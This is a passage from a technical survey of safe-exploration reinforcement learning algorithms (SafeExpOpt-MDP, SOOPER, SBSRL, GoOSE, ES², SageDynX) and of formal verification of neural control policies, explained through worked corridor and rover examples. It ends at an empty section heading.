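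This design keeps the agent safe with high probability, but it doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. Wachi and colleagues proved that, at all but a limited number of steps, the score the agent computes is close to

η V̂\* + (1 − η) V̄\*,

where V̂\* is the best possible value if all uncertain states are safe and V̄\* is the best possible value if none are. In general, no policy earns this mixture in the real environment. The theorem also doesn't show that the uncertain ground ever shrinks, so the agent could keep optimising the wrong mixture. Wachi and Sui later listed the algorithm as having a probabilistic guarantee for safety and none for optimality, and designed SNO-MDP to provide both.

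The way SafeExpOpt-MDP defines uncertain states adds to the problem. It rules out a state only if the state's safety value would fall below the threshold even if safety rose as steeply as possible from a measured neighbour. Some states can therefore stay uncertain however accurately the agent measures around them. If the model predicts a high reward in such a state, the gap may never close, and the agent can keep returning to the edge of the safe region without ever entering that state.

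The gap also helps little when the agent doesn't know where the reward is. In one simulation, Wachi and colleagues placed a rover on a 1.75-kilometre square of real terrain near Holden Crater on Mars, with reward only inside a region of scientific interest. The ground around the starting point was safe but offered no reward, so all moves looked equally good and the rover wandered at random. Once it found the region, it tended to stay there. The algorithm collected more reward than the two earlier methods in the comparison, but its search for the region relied mostly on luck.

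### The corridor with a joint agent

Suppose a joint agent looks only one step ahead. It knows the rewards in its two seed cells and expects 0.1 everywhere else. Its first reading in cell 2 certifies cell 3, but the agent stays in cell 2 because the reward there is 0.3 and it expects only 0.1 in cell 3. It therefore never takes the reading in cell 3 that would certify cell 4. With γ = 0.9, its return is 3, the same as if it had never explored.

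A longer planning horizon helps if the agent knows something about the states ahead. Suppose it can forecast the rewards correctly but doesn't know the hazards. Over the next two steps, moving to cell 3 and then cell 4 is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0, while staying in cell 2 is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. The agent will move only if it treats cell 4, which it has not yet certified, as possibly safe. If it plans only within the pessimistic set, cell 2 remains the best choice at any horizon.

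SafeExpOpt-MDP combines both views. With the same forecast and an unlimited horizon, its choice in cell 2 looks like this:

| Next cell | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Gap | Score, η = 0.5 | Score, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 2 | 3.00 | 8.49 | 5.49 | 5.75 | 4.10 |
| Move to 3 | 2.80 | 9.10 | 6.30 | 5.95 | 4.06 |

With η = 0.5, the value Wachi and colleagues used in their experiments, the agent moves to cell 3, certifies cell 4 and settles there after two moves. Its return is 8.49, the best possible. In cell 4 the gap is zero because no uncertain cell could yield more than 1 per step, so the agent never surveys the rest of the corridor. With η = 0.2 it stays in cell 2 forever. The threshold between these outcomes is about η = 0.25, but the agent cannot determine this in advance.

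An exploration bonus can get the agent out of cell 2 without any forecast. Suppose the agent adds 0.5 to the expected reward of every cell it has not visited. Even looking only one step ahead, it now prefers cell 3, at 0.6, to cell 2. It then moves to cell 4, also at 0.6, finds a reward of 1 and stays. Any bonus between 0.2 and 0.9 has this effect. With a smaller bonus, the agent stays in cell 2. With a larger one, it continues past cell 4 to cell 10, where looking one step ahead gives it no reason to go back.

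### SOOPER: an optimistic planner with a cautious fallback

Listing safe states becomes impractical when the state consists of dozens of continuous numbers. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues proposed in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, relies instead on its cautious starting policy. Before each action, the agent checks that

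cost so far + γ^t Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget for the episode and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking action a now and following the cautious policy afterwards. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 15, and there is no discounting. It may take an action with a forecast of 8, but not one with a forecast of 11. If an action fails the check, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

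Like the practical version of ActSafe, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to its cost forecast instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics. Wendl and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes this forecast at least as high as the true worst case.

Optimism comes in when the agent plans. It practises in a simulation built from its learned model, where it can try unsafe behaviour without harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as an action would fail the check, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. Until then, each simulated step is worth

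r(s, a) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about the next state. The two weights multiply the same quantity because knowing the dynamics better helps in two ways. It improves the agent's reward predictions, and it lowers the pessimistic cost forecast, so more policies pass the check. Reward is part of the objective in every episode, which makes SOOPER a joint method.

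Wendl and colleagues proved a limit on its regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with an agent that knew the best safe policy from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the budget on expected cost, and the regret is at most a constant times

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the most that the data could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed fixed, 100 times as many episodes would cause only 10 times the regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. Γ actually grows with the amount of data, and the limit implies that the average loss vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. For very smooth dynamics it does. Unlike the guarantees for ActSafe and SNO-MDP, this one also counts the reward lost in the early episodes.

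The proof divides the loss into two parts. One comes from takeovers that interrupt even a perfectly safe policy because the forecast is too pessimistic. The other comes from planning with an imperfect model. Both shrink as the agent learns the dynamics, and the bonus encourages the agent to collect the data that reduces them.

#### Experiments with SOOPER

The main test used five simulated control tasks. In each, the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics, and the agent continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that satisfied it.

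Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive past three tyres to a goal. The controller issued 60 commands per second, and delays in steering and position tracking made the car hard to predict. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy while keeping within the budget. In another version, the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

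In further tests, when simulated episodes did not end at a takeover, the agent had no reason to avoid takeovers and failed to reach the best safe performance on two tasks. On a cart-and-pole task, the agent did not expand the safe region when the bonus was small and lost reward to unnecessary exploration when it was large, though the size of the bonus mattered less as training went on.

These experiments used ensembles of neural networks instead of the Gaussian processes in the theory, so the proofs don't strictly apply to them. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn safely while it collects reward. They don't show that it learns faster than an agent that explores first, because none of the competing algorithms was a two-stage method.

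### SBSRL: explore only when the best-paying policy teaches too little

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exploration bonuses are hard to tune and can send an agent to irrelevant places. Their algorithm, SBSRL, replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of exploration. In each episode it looks for the policy π that solves

maximise the predicted reward of π

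subject to cost of π in model m ≤ d − Δ, for m = 1, …, M

and expected uncertainty along the path of π ≥ u.

Suppose the minimum required uncertainty u is 10. If the highest-reward safe policy has an uncertainty of 12, the agent uses it. If that policy has an uncertainty of 7, the agent must choose the highest-reward safe policy with an uncertainty of at least 10. Learning ends when no safe policy can reach the minimum, and the agent then adopts the policy with the highest predicted reward. SBSRL therefore has a stopping rule, as two-stage methods do, but it maximises reward in every episode before stopping.

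The M models in the safety constraint are random draws from a Gaussian process over the possible dynamics. If at least one is close to the true dynamics, a policy that is safe in all of them by a small margin Δ is also safe in reality. But getting a close draw can take many samples. If one draw in 10,000 is close enough, the agent needs about 46,000 draws for a 99 per cent chance of having one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 with neural networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety they observed.

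They proved that, with enough samples, every episode meets the budget on expected cost with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and learning ends after a finite number of episodes with a near-optimal policy. The required number of episodes grows roughly with Γ³/ε². The reward guarantee applies only to the final policy and doesn't limit the reward lost during learning, so it is weaker than SOOPER's in that respect.

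#### Experiments with SBSRL

On the same two small tasks as ActSafe, the pendulum and the pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only against the average prediction violated the constraint on both tasks.

The pendulum task also directly tests the case for joint learning. Vignola and colleagues ran ActSafe with three and with five episodes of pure exploration before it switched to optimising reward. SBSRL converged on the best policy sooner than either. In the first episode, the exploration minimum made little difference because the highest-reward policy was already informative enough. Pursuing reward also gave the agent the information it needed, as advocates of joint methods would expect, but this is one simple task on which the agent receives useful reward signals from the start. On ActSafe's harder cart-and-pole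 task with sparse rewards, a separate exploration phase had worked better than an exploration bonus.

SBSRL still requires tuning. The theoretical value of u is hard to estimate, so Vignola and colleagues chose u by experiment and kept it fixed. If u is too high, no safe policy can reach it for long, and the agent soon behaves as if it had no exploration requirement. If u is very low, the agent may end up with a better policy, but it takes longer to find it.

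Another test of SBSRL used a race car like the one in the SOOPER experiments and started from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. Over three runs of 75 episodes each, SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and kept collision costs within the budget. The version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher collision costs during training.

### Can a joint rule get stuck?

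An agent that weighs reward at every step may settle for a good option and never certify the options that lead to a better one. Sui and colleagues observed this when they compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm, Safe-UCB, which always picks the certified option with the highest upper bound on reward. In tests on 100 random functions, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. Safe-UCB sometimes ignored options just above the safety threshold because their rewards were low, although sampling them would have allowed it to certify better ones. On film ratings and on data from spinal stimulation in rats, however, the two algorithms sampled options of very similar average quality.

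The corridor shows the same weakness if the reward in cell 9 is 2 per step instead of 0.1. The agent with a bonus of 0.5 still settles in cell 4, because its estimate for cell 5 is only 0.6, and it never discovers cell 9. SafeExpOpt-MDP has no protection against this, while SafeOpt avoids it by measuring expanders regardless of their reward, which requires building a complete map.

SOOPER's regret bound rules out a permanent trap only if four conditions hold. The bonus must be as large as the proof requires, the model's uncertainty estimates must be reliable, the best safe policy must stay strictly below the budget, and the cautious policy's expected future cost from every state must be no higher than the best policy's.

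That last requirement can fail even when the cautious policy is safe from the starting point. Suppose the budget is 10 and the best route crosses a rough patch at a total cost of 8. Halfway across, the agent has used 4. If the cautious policy would turn back at a further cost of 7, the forecast total is 11 and the check fails. More data won't help, because 7 is the true cost of turning back. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases SOOPER converges only to the best policy it can safely reach with that fallback.

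SBSRL's guarantee requires that the agent be able to get from the initial safe policies to the best policy through a continuous series of small changes, with every policy along the way safe by a margin. If every route passes through unsafe policies, the guarantee covers only the policies that the agent can reach safely. The exploration minimum must also be as low as the theorem requires, so that learning doesn't end while the agent could still learn something important from a safe policy. In practice, experimenters tune SOOPER's bonus and SBSRL's minimum for good results within a limited number of trials, so a deployed agent can still settle too early even when the theorem rules this out for its idealised version.

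## Certifying only the states the reward makes worth reaching

An agent needs certificates only for the states it is going to visit. A policy's return depends on the rewards along its own path, so certifying states that no good policy visits uses up trials without improving the return. Turchetta and colleagues built GoOSE on this argument. They write that earlier methods with guarantees treat learning the safe region as a proxy for the real objective, and they show a run in which StageOpt keeps measuring options near the safety threshold even though it has already certified the best one.

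The waste is small in a corridor, which has only one edge to explore. A square region 100 cells wide has 396 cells along its edge, and a cube of the same width has 58,808 on its surface. If the reward lies in one direction, most of those cells are irrelevant, but a two-stage agent still measures at every cell that might be an expander.

An agent that leaves some states uncertified may settle too early, as some joint agents do. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a robot that always heads for the best point it has already certified.

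Goal-directed methods avoid the trap by comparing two values. Let V_low be the best return the agent can count on, using only the pessimistic safe set and the lowest plausible rewards. Let V_high be the best return it could get if the whole optimistic safe set proved safe and paid the highest plausible rewards. As long as the bounds hold, no policy the agent could ever certify is worth more than V_high, so further safety exploration can add at most

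V_high − V_low.

If this gap is small, the agent can stop exploring. If it is large, the agent can measure near the uncertified states that the plan behind V_high passes through, since those might be worth certifying.

SafeExpOpt-MDP computes a similar gap, but uses it only to score its next move. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, gives the agent a bonus for uncertainty wherever the agent finds it, even where the reward could never be high. A goal-directed agent first checks whether resolving the uncertainty could change its plan.

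### GoOSE: an ordinary optimiser picks the target

GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) is an add-on for existing algorithms. The designer supplies an optimiser that knows nothing about safety, which Turchetta and colleagues call the oracle. It could be GP-UCB for stimulation patterns or a route planner for a rover. GoOSE then works as follows:

1. The oracle proposes a point from the optimistic safe set.
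2. If the point is already in the pessimistic safe set, the agent tries it and passes the reward reading to the oracle.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes safety readings at certified points that bear on the proposal, and updates both safe sets after each reading.
4. If the proposal enters the pessimistic set, the agent tries it. If it drops out of the optimistic set, the agent discards it and the oracle proposes another.

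For example, GP-UCB might propose a strong stimulation pattern because it could give the patient a firm grip. The physician would first ask about comfort at milder, certified patterns, and would measure the grip only after certifying the strong one. If the physician cannot certify the strong pattern, the oracle gets no data on its reward but has one fewer pattern to choose from.

The oracle has to choose from the optimistic set. If it chose from the pessimistic set, it would never propose anything that required exploration, and if it chose from all points, it would keep proposing ones the agent had already ruled out.

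#### Deciding where to measure

In step 3, GoOSE lists its learning targets, the points in the optimistic set that it cannot yet certify as satisfying the constraint. A heuristic prioritises each target by its relevance to the proposal. Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the path through the optimistic set from the target to the proposal with the lowest total weight, and giving higher priority to targets whose paths have lower weights.

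GoOSE then takes the highest-priority targets that a reading at some certified point might certify immediately. Among the certified points that could do this, it measures the one with the widest safety interval. Suppose the oracle has proposed a rock to the east of the rover, and four certified squares are expanders:

| Certified square | Width of its safety interval | Path to the rock from the ground it might certify |
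|---|---|---|
| West edge | 6 degrees | 40 metres |
| North edge | 5 degrees | 25 metres |
| East edge, square A | 4 degrees | 6 metres |
| East edge, square B | 3 degrees | 6 metres |

SafeMDP would drive to the west edge, where the interval is widest. GoOSE would measure at square A. If its estimates of the slopes at A and B were already accurate enough and it still couldn't certify the ground beyond them, it would turn to the north edge, where there might be a way round.

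The designer can choose the cost function used to plan the path. If the cost of a step grows with its length, the best path is a chain of short hops, each easy to certify from the last. If the cost is low between points whose safety values are closely related, the path runs through the places most informative about the proposal. For a rover with a fixed destination, Turchetta and colleagues score each target by adding the cost of reaching it over certified ground to κ times the cost of continuing to the destination over optimistic ground. Setting κ above 1 favours targets near the destination, so the rover tends to find a complete route sooner.

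A poor heuristic wastes readings but does not make the agent unsafe, because the agent still visits only the pessimistic safe set. It also can't keep the agent measuring forever, because the proof limits how many readings each point can need before its interval is narrow enough, regardless of their order. If every target has the same priority, GoOSE explores as SafeMDP does. In their 2024 paper, Prajapat and colleagues proved a similar result for continuous spaces, where any reading at a sufficiently uncertain place counts as progress. The agent can therefore measure close to its goal instead of travelling to the most uncertain place.

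GoOSE can also certify more states from each reading. SafeMDP extends its safe set by one step per iteration, while GoOSE repeats the certification rule within each iteration until it adds no new states. In a chain of 100 cells where the bound on each cell is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs 99 iterations to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one.

#### When to give up on a proposal

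With noisy readings, the agent could keep sampling a borderline proposal forever without settling whether it is safe. GoOSE prevents this with an accuracy limit ε. It stops taking readings at a point once the point's safety interval is no wider than ε, and it subtracts ε from the upper bound when it computes the optimistic set.

In the rover example, a proposed square lies 4 metres from the nearest certified one, and the slope can change by 2 degrees per metre. The certified square must therefore have a safety value of at least 8 to certify the proposal. Its interval runs from 6 to 10, and ε is 1. The lower bound is too low to certify the proposal, but the upper bound minus ε is 9, so the proposal stays in the optimistic set and the rover takes more readings. Three outcomes are possible:

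| Interval after more readings | Lower bound | Upper bound minus ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 to 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | certified |
| 6.5 to 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | discarded |
| 7.7 to 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | discarded |

In the last row, the true value might be 8.3, in which case an agent that knew it exactly would have certified the proposal. The agent gives up such cases to get a definite answer. Once an interval is no wider than ε, its upper bound minus ε cannot exceed its lower bound, so if the square's upper bound still keeps a proposal in the optimistic set, its lower bound is high enough to certify that proposal. With a smaller ε, the agent loses fewer borderline proposals but needs more readings. GoOSE takes these readings only at points relevant to a proposal, whereas a two-stage method takes them at every expander.

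Turchetta and colleagues also proved that, after a limited number of safety readings, the oracle makes the same choices as it would if it had been given the final safe set from the start. This requires the oracle to always make the same proposal from the same data. Any guarantee the oracle has for ordinary problems, such as GP-UCB's guarantee of finding a near-best option, then carries over to the safe version.

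#### Random moves and distant targets

GoOSE assumes that every move takes the agent to its intended destination. Shinde and colleagues kept its targets, priorities and expanders but allowed for a rover that skids. Their robot plans with the most likely result of each move, while ensuring that every possible result leaves it on ground from which it can safely return. It replans if it skids off its path. Their version for continuous spaces drops the return requirement to make the computation manageable, so the robot still avoids unsafe states but may get stuck before finishing its task.

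Another rule is to choose the measurement that would most reduce the uncertainty about the target. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, analysed this rule for cases where the agent may take readings only in one region but the targets lie outside it. Suppose the slope at certified square P is very uncertain and has a correlation of 0.2 with the slope at the target, while the slope at certified square Q is less uncertain but has a correlation of 0.9. In a Gaussian process, a noise-free reading at P would remove 0.2² = 4 per cent of the variance at the target, and one at Q would remove 0.9² = 81 per cent. A rule that chose the most uncertain certified square would measure P.

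Hübotter and colleagues proved that the variance at each target falls towards the lowest level achievable with readings from inside the permitted region. Their bound falls faster when the agent has fewer targets to learn about, which supports the case for exploring with a goal. But for targets outside the region, the lowest level is usually above zero. If Q were the only certified square, 19 per cent of the variance at the target would remain however often the rover measured at Q. An agent therefore often has to certify a series of intermediate points before it can tell whether a distant proposal is safe.

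### ES²: could leaving the certified region pay?

SNO-MDP's optional early-stopping check is called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety). After each safety measurement, the agent builds a second decision problem that covers the whole optimistic safe set. Wachi and Sui define its rewards as

r′(s) = μ_r(s) − √α σ_r(s) if s is certified

r′(s) = μ_r(s) + √α σ_r(s) if s is uncertified.

The agent assigns each certified state the lowest reward it could plausibly have, and each uncertified state the highest. It then uses value iteration to find the best policy under these rewards and checks that policy's next move from every certified state. If all those moves lead to certified states, the agent stops safety exploration.

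The comparison deliberately favours leaving, because it sets the lowest estimate for staying against the highest estimate for moving. Suppose the best certified square gives a reward between 0.9 and 1.1 per step, and its only uncertified neighbour gives between 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth at least 9 and settling in the neighbour at most 8, so the agent has no reason to certify the neighbour. If the neighbour's reward could be as high as 1.3, settling there could be worth 13, so the agent keeps exploring.

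ES² determines when the agent stops but not where it measures. Until the test succeeds, SNO-MDP keeps travelling to the expander with the widest interval, so in the earlier example it would still begin at the west edge. ES² lets SNO-MDP skip the end of a survey, whereas GoOSE can also avoid detours at the beginning.

After an early stop, SNO-MDP limits its second step to the states that the test policy enters. Wachi and Sui's proof that the result is still near-optimal assumes that the best next state is among them. That assumption can fail when the agent has certified a state without learning its reward. Suppose cell A has a reward of 1, the agent has certified cell B from A, and no other cells are left to explore. B's reward could be anything from 0 to 2. The test treats it as 0, so its policy stays in A and the second step never tries B, even if B's reward is 2. Allowing the whole certified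 region in the second step would solve this, because the agent would then treat B's reward as 2 and visit it. Such cases should be rarer when the agent can see the rewards in neighbouring cells, as it could in Wachi and Sui's synthetic tests.

#### P-ES²: weighing the chance that a state is safe

ES² assumes that every uncertified state will turn out to be safe. It can therefore keep the agent exploring because of a high possible reward in a place that is almost certainly dangerous. Wachi and Sui proposed a practical variant, P-ES², that takes the odds into account. The Gaussian process gives the probability that a state is safe,

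p(s) = Φ((μ_g(s) − h) / σ_g(s)),

where μ_g and σ_g are the predicted safety value and its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the prediction is half a standard deviation above the threshold, p is about 0.69. In the test problem, a move to state s′ succeeds with probability p(s′). Otherwise the agent falls into an imaginary state where it earns nothing forever. The value of a state is then

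V(s) = max p(s′) [r′(s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the maximum runs over the states in the optimistic set that the agent can reach in one move. The stopping rule is the same as before.

P-ES² stops sooner, but Wachi and Sui could not guarantee that its final policy is near-optimal, and it can miss a better state. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in a certified cell, so staying there has a discounted value of 10 with γ = 0.9. A neighbouring cell has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and might give 1.3 per step. ES² would continue exploring because staying in the neighbouring cell could be worth 13. Under P-ES², the best plan that uses the neighbouring cell is to visit it once and come back, which is worth 0.9 × (1.3 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.27. This is less than 10, so P-ES² stops exploring.

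The formula is too pessimistic here for two reasons. It applies the 90 per cent chance again at every step the agent spends in the neighbouring cell, although a cell that is safe now will still be safe on the next step. It also assumes that exploring puts the agent's whole future at risk, but the agent can take more readings from the certified side and stay there if the neighbour proves unsafe.

### SageDynX: learning how to move without starting again

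Like GoOSE and SNO-MDP, SageMPC (Prajapat et al., 2024) assumes that the agent knows how its actions move it. It is for robots, such as cars, that face unknown obstacles. It compares the best resting place in the optimistic set with the best one in the pessimistic set. If the pessimistic one is at least as good, the robot goes there and stops exploring. Otherwise, the robot takes a measurement at a safe place that helps it find out whether it can reach the optimistic one.

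SageDynX, from the 2025 paper by Prajapat and colleagues, applies the same idea when the reward and constraints are known but the dynamics are not. For example, a racing car's controller may be given the edges of the track and the line to follow, but not how the tyres will respond at speed. It also has to learn in a single continuous run, without the car being reset to the start line.

The agent keeps a set of plausible dynamics, meaning all those consistent with its data. It also has a safe set of states in which it knows how to remain indefinitely. It plans H steps ahead and checks policies against two definitions of safety. A policy is pessimistically safe if, under all the plausible dynamics, it satisfies the constraints at every step and ends in the safe set. It is optimistically safe if it does so with a margin ε under at least one of the plausible dynamics.

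#### Comparing the two values

The optimistic value is the highest reward that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any plausible dynamics. For the pessimistic value, the agent considers only pessimistically safe policies. It predicts the reward J(π) of each with the average of its model and subtracts a penalty for possible errors:

J(π) − L_r Σₕ Σᵢ Lⁱ w(xᵢ, uᵢ), summed over h = 0, …, H − 1 and i = 0, …, h.

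w(xᵢ, uᵢ) is the width of the model's uncertainty about the result of action uᵢ in state xᵢ. L limits how much a small difference in state can grow in one step, and L_r limits how much it can change the reward. The inner sum accounts for errors that build up along the path. For example, a car that turns into a corner slightly late is further off its line when it leaves the corner.

The penalty depends only on uncertainty along the policy's own path, so the car can ignore how it would behave in manoeuvres it has no reason to make. However, the penalty can grow quickly with the planning horizon. With L_r = 1, a width of 0.1 everywhere and a horizon of 10 steps, it is 5.5 if L = 1 but 32 if L = 1.5. When errors grow quickly, the agent needs a very accurate model along its path before the two values can come close.

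SageDynX stops learning when

pessimistic value ≥ optimistic value − Kε,

where K is a constant. If Kε is 3, an optimistic value of 50 and a pessimistic value of 46 mean that the agent must continue. If new data change these to 49 and 47, it can stop. It then returns to the safe set, moves to the best starting point there and follows the best pessimistic policy. Prajapat and colleagues proved that this policy's reward over the planning horizon is close to the best that the agent could have achieved from the safe set. Among other conditions, the agent must already know the dynamics accurately inside the safe set. The result doesn't cover rewards beyond the horizon.

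#### Finding something worth measuring

While the two values are too far apart, the agent looks for a policy that is pessimistically safe from its current state and that, under some plausible dynamics, passes through a state where the uncertainty is at least ε_d. If many policies qualify, the designer can choose how to rank them. Prajapat and colleagues suggest preferring policies that take informative measurements close to the optimistic path, since the agent needs an accurate model only there.

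The agent cannot be sure of reaching the state it has chosen, because it doesn't yet know how it moves. Earlier methods for exploring unknown constraints assume that it can go exactly where it wants to measure. SageDynX doesn't need this assumption, because the agent learns something either way. If it arrives, it takes the measurement it wanted. If it ends up far away, its model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the route, and the data from that stretch will improve the model. For this argument to work, the planning threshold ε_d must be higher than ε_c, the uncertainty that an actual measurement needs to count as informative, to allow for drift between the planned path and the real one.

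After an informative measurement, the agent updates its model and plans again from its current state. It always has a policy that would return it to the safe set under any plausible dynamics, but it doesn't have to follow that policy. A car can therefore keep driving round the track as it learns instead of returning to the pits after every reading. If the agent can't safely reach any informative state, it goes back to the safe set and searches from there. Prajapat and colleagues included this step for the proof and say that it is rarely needed in practice.

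SageDynX can still end up learning the dynamics everywhere. If there is always an unexplored manoeuvre that might be better, the optimistic value stays high and the agent has to rule out these manoeuvres one at a time.

### The corridor under two beliefs about reward

In the twelve-cell corridor, the agent again starts in cell 2 and knows the rewards in its two seed cells. It applies the ES² test after each reading, assigning a reward of 0 to each certified cell it has not visited. If it stops early, the whole certified region remains available in the second step.

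Suppose the agent knows that no cell has a reward above 1. In cell 2, its first reading certifies cell 3. Staying is worth 3, but walking through cell 3 to cell 4 could be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the test fails and the agent moves to cell 3. There it certifies cell 4, and the test fails again because the uncertified cells beyond might have a reward of 1. The agent moves to cell 4, finds a reward of 1 and certifies cell 5. Staying in cell 4 is worth 10, which no other policy can exceed. Even from cell 5, moving on to cell 6 could be worth no more than going back to cell 4. If the agent settles ties in favour of certified cells, exploration ends after 2 moves, and the agent never surveys cells 6 to 12.

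Now suppose an unseen cell might give a reward of 2. The agent reaches cell 4 as before, but walking through cell 5 to cell 6 could be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for staying. It goes on to cell 5, finds a reward of 0.1 and faces the same choice about the cells beyond. It keeps going until the reading in cell 10 rules out cells 11 and 12, then walks back to cell 4. It makes 14 moves in total, as many as the two-stage agent. GoOSE would take the same routes in both cases if its oracle were a planner that assumed the highest possible reward in every unseen cell.

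Partial knowledge gives a result in between. Suppose a photograph from orbit shows that cells 5 and 6 might give a reward of 2, but that no cell beyond them could give more than 0.5. The agent then goes as far as cell 6 and returns to cell 4, which takes 6 moves.

| What the agent knows about unseen rewards | Moves before it settles in cell 4 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No cell pays more than 1 | 2 | 8.5 |
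| Cells 5 and 6 might pay 2, later cells at most 0.5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Any unseen cell might pay 2 | 14 | 4.0 |

The hazards, rewards and algorithm are the same in all three rows, so the saving comes entirely from what the agent knows about reward. If the agent models reward with a Gaussian process, the saving depends on the prior. With a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and √α = 2, every cell far from the data has an upper bound on reward of 2, so the agent behaves as in the last row of the table. Goal-directed methods have a clearer advantage when the agent knows the reward function in advance, as in driving to a fixed destination or following a racing line.

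The ES² test is also very sensitive to the reward limit. If the reward in unseen cells could be as high as 1.05 instead of 1, the test fails at cell 5 and the agent again surveys the whole corridor, although the most it could gain over staying in cell 4 is 0.5. With a stopping margin like SageDynX's, the agent would stay in cell 4 if it accepted a possible loss of 0.5.

Setting the limit too low causes a different problem. Suppose the agent's reward model assumes that no cell gives a reward above 1, but cell 9 gives 2. The agent stops in cell 4 after 2 moves and never detects the higher reward. Its safety certificates remain valid because they don't depend on the reward model, but its policy is no longer near-optimal.

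## Formal verification of neural policies: before, during or after training

The agents in earlier sections learn about hazards by taking readings, and their certificates hold with a stated probability. If engineers can instead write down how a system moves and which of its states are unsafe, a computer can try to prove that a policy avoids those states. This takes computing time but no trials. As long as the written model is right, the proof covers every state in a region, including states the agent has never visited.

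Safety is hard to prove when the policy is a neural network, because nobody can tell from thousands of weights what the network will do in every state. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to get formal guarantees, which are verifying the network itself and shielding, where a proven filter sits between the agent and its environment.

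Engineers can do formal verification before, during or after training. Verifying before training resembles a two-stage method, and verifying during training resembles a joint one. Verifying after training reverses the two-stage order, because the agent optimises reward first and engineers then certify only the final policy.

### What a proof has to show

Suppose a policy steers a car towards the centre of its lane, and x is the car's distance from the centre in metres. At each step the policy removes a fifth of that distance, and wind pushes the car by up to 0.1 metres either way:

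next x = 0.8x + wind.

The car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, and anything beyond 1 metre is unsafe.

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states the system could be in after each step. Here the car could be up to 0.26 metres from the centre after one step and up to 0.308 after two. If the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre, it will still be within 0.5 metres after the next step, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 is therefore an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. An inductive invariant proves safety for every step, not just those for which reachable states have been computed.

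A *barrier function* expresses the same idea by assigning a number to each state. The number must be at or below some threshold in every starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and no step may take it from at or below the threshold to above it. In the example, |x| is a barrier function with a threshold of 0.5.

A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Without wind, |x| is also a Lyapunov function, because 0.8|x| is less than |x|. It proves that the car approaches the centre. It also proves safety, because |x| starts at 0.2 or less and only falls, so it can never reach 1.

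### Checking the finished network

The simplest plan is to train a policy for reward alone and then try to prove that it is safe. A neural network now replaces the rule 0.8x, and the prover must show that a condition such as "V falls" holds at infinitely many states.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how a leading tool verifies a condition on a neural policy. The engineer writes the condition as F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box, where F combines the policy, the system's dynamics and the certificate. The tool then finds a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. If the lowest value of that function is positive, F is positive throughout the box. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where linear functions fit more closely, and tries again.

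For example, suppose the tool shows that F(x) ≥ 2x + 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The lowest value of this bound is −0.5, so it does not prove the condition for the whole box. On the right half, from 0 to 1, the bound is at least 1.5, which proves the condition there. On the left half, the tool might find the closer bound F(x) ≥ x + 1.2, whose lowest value is 0.2, and this completes the proof. The tool can also return a counterexample, which is a state where the condition fails, or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

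Li and colleagues write that older methods, which pass exact constraints to general-purpose solvers, scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Their tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a single graphics processor. But the number of boxes can still grow quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes when there is one state variable, and multiplies it by 64 when there are six.

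On two benchmarks from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the *VNN-COMP 2026* (2026) results list solving times from under a second to hundreds of seconds for a single question about a single network. Tools often found a counterexample within a few seconds, but proving that a property held tended to take much longer. These networks were not control policies, and a check on a policy must also cover how the system it controls moves.

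Another way to verify a trained policy is to group states by simple conditions, such as whether the fuel is below 10 litres, and search for a path from the starting groups to an unsafe one. If the real policy cannot follow that path, the tool adds conditions that divide the groups more finely. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. In their experiments, only their approach proved any policy safe.

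#### What to do when the check fails

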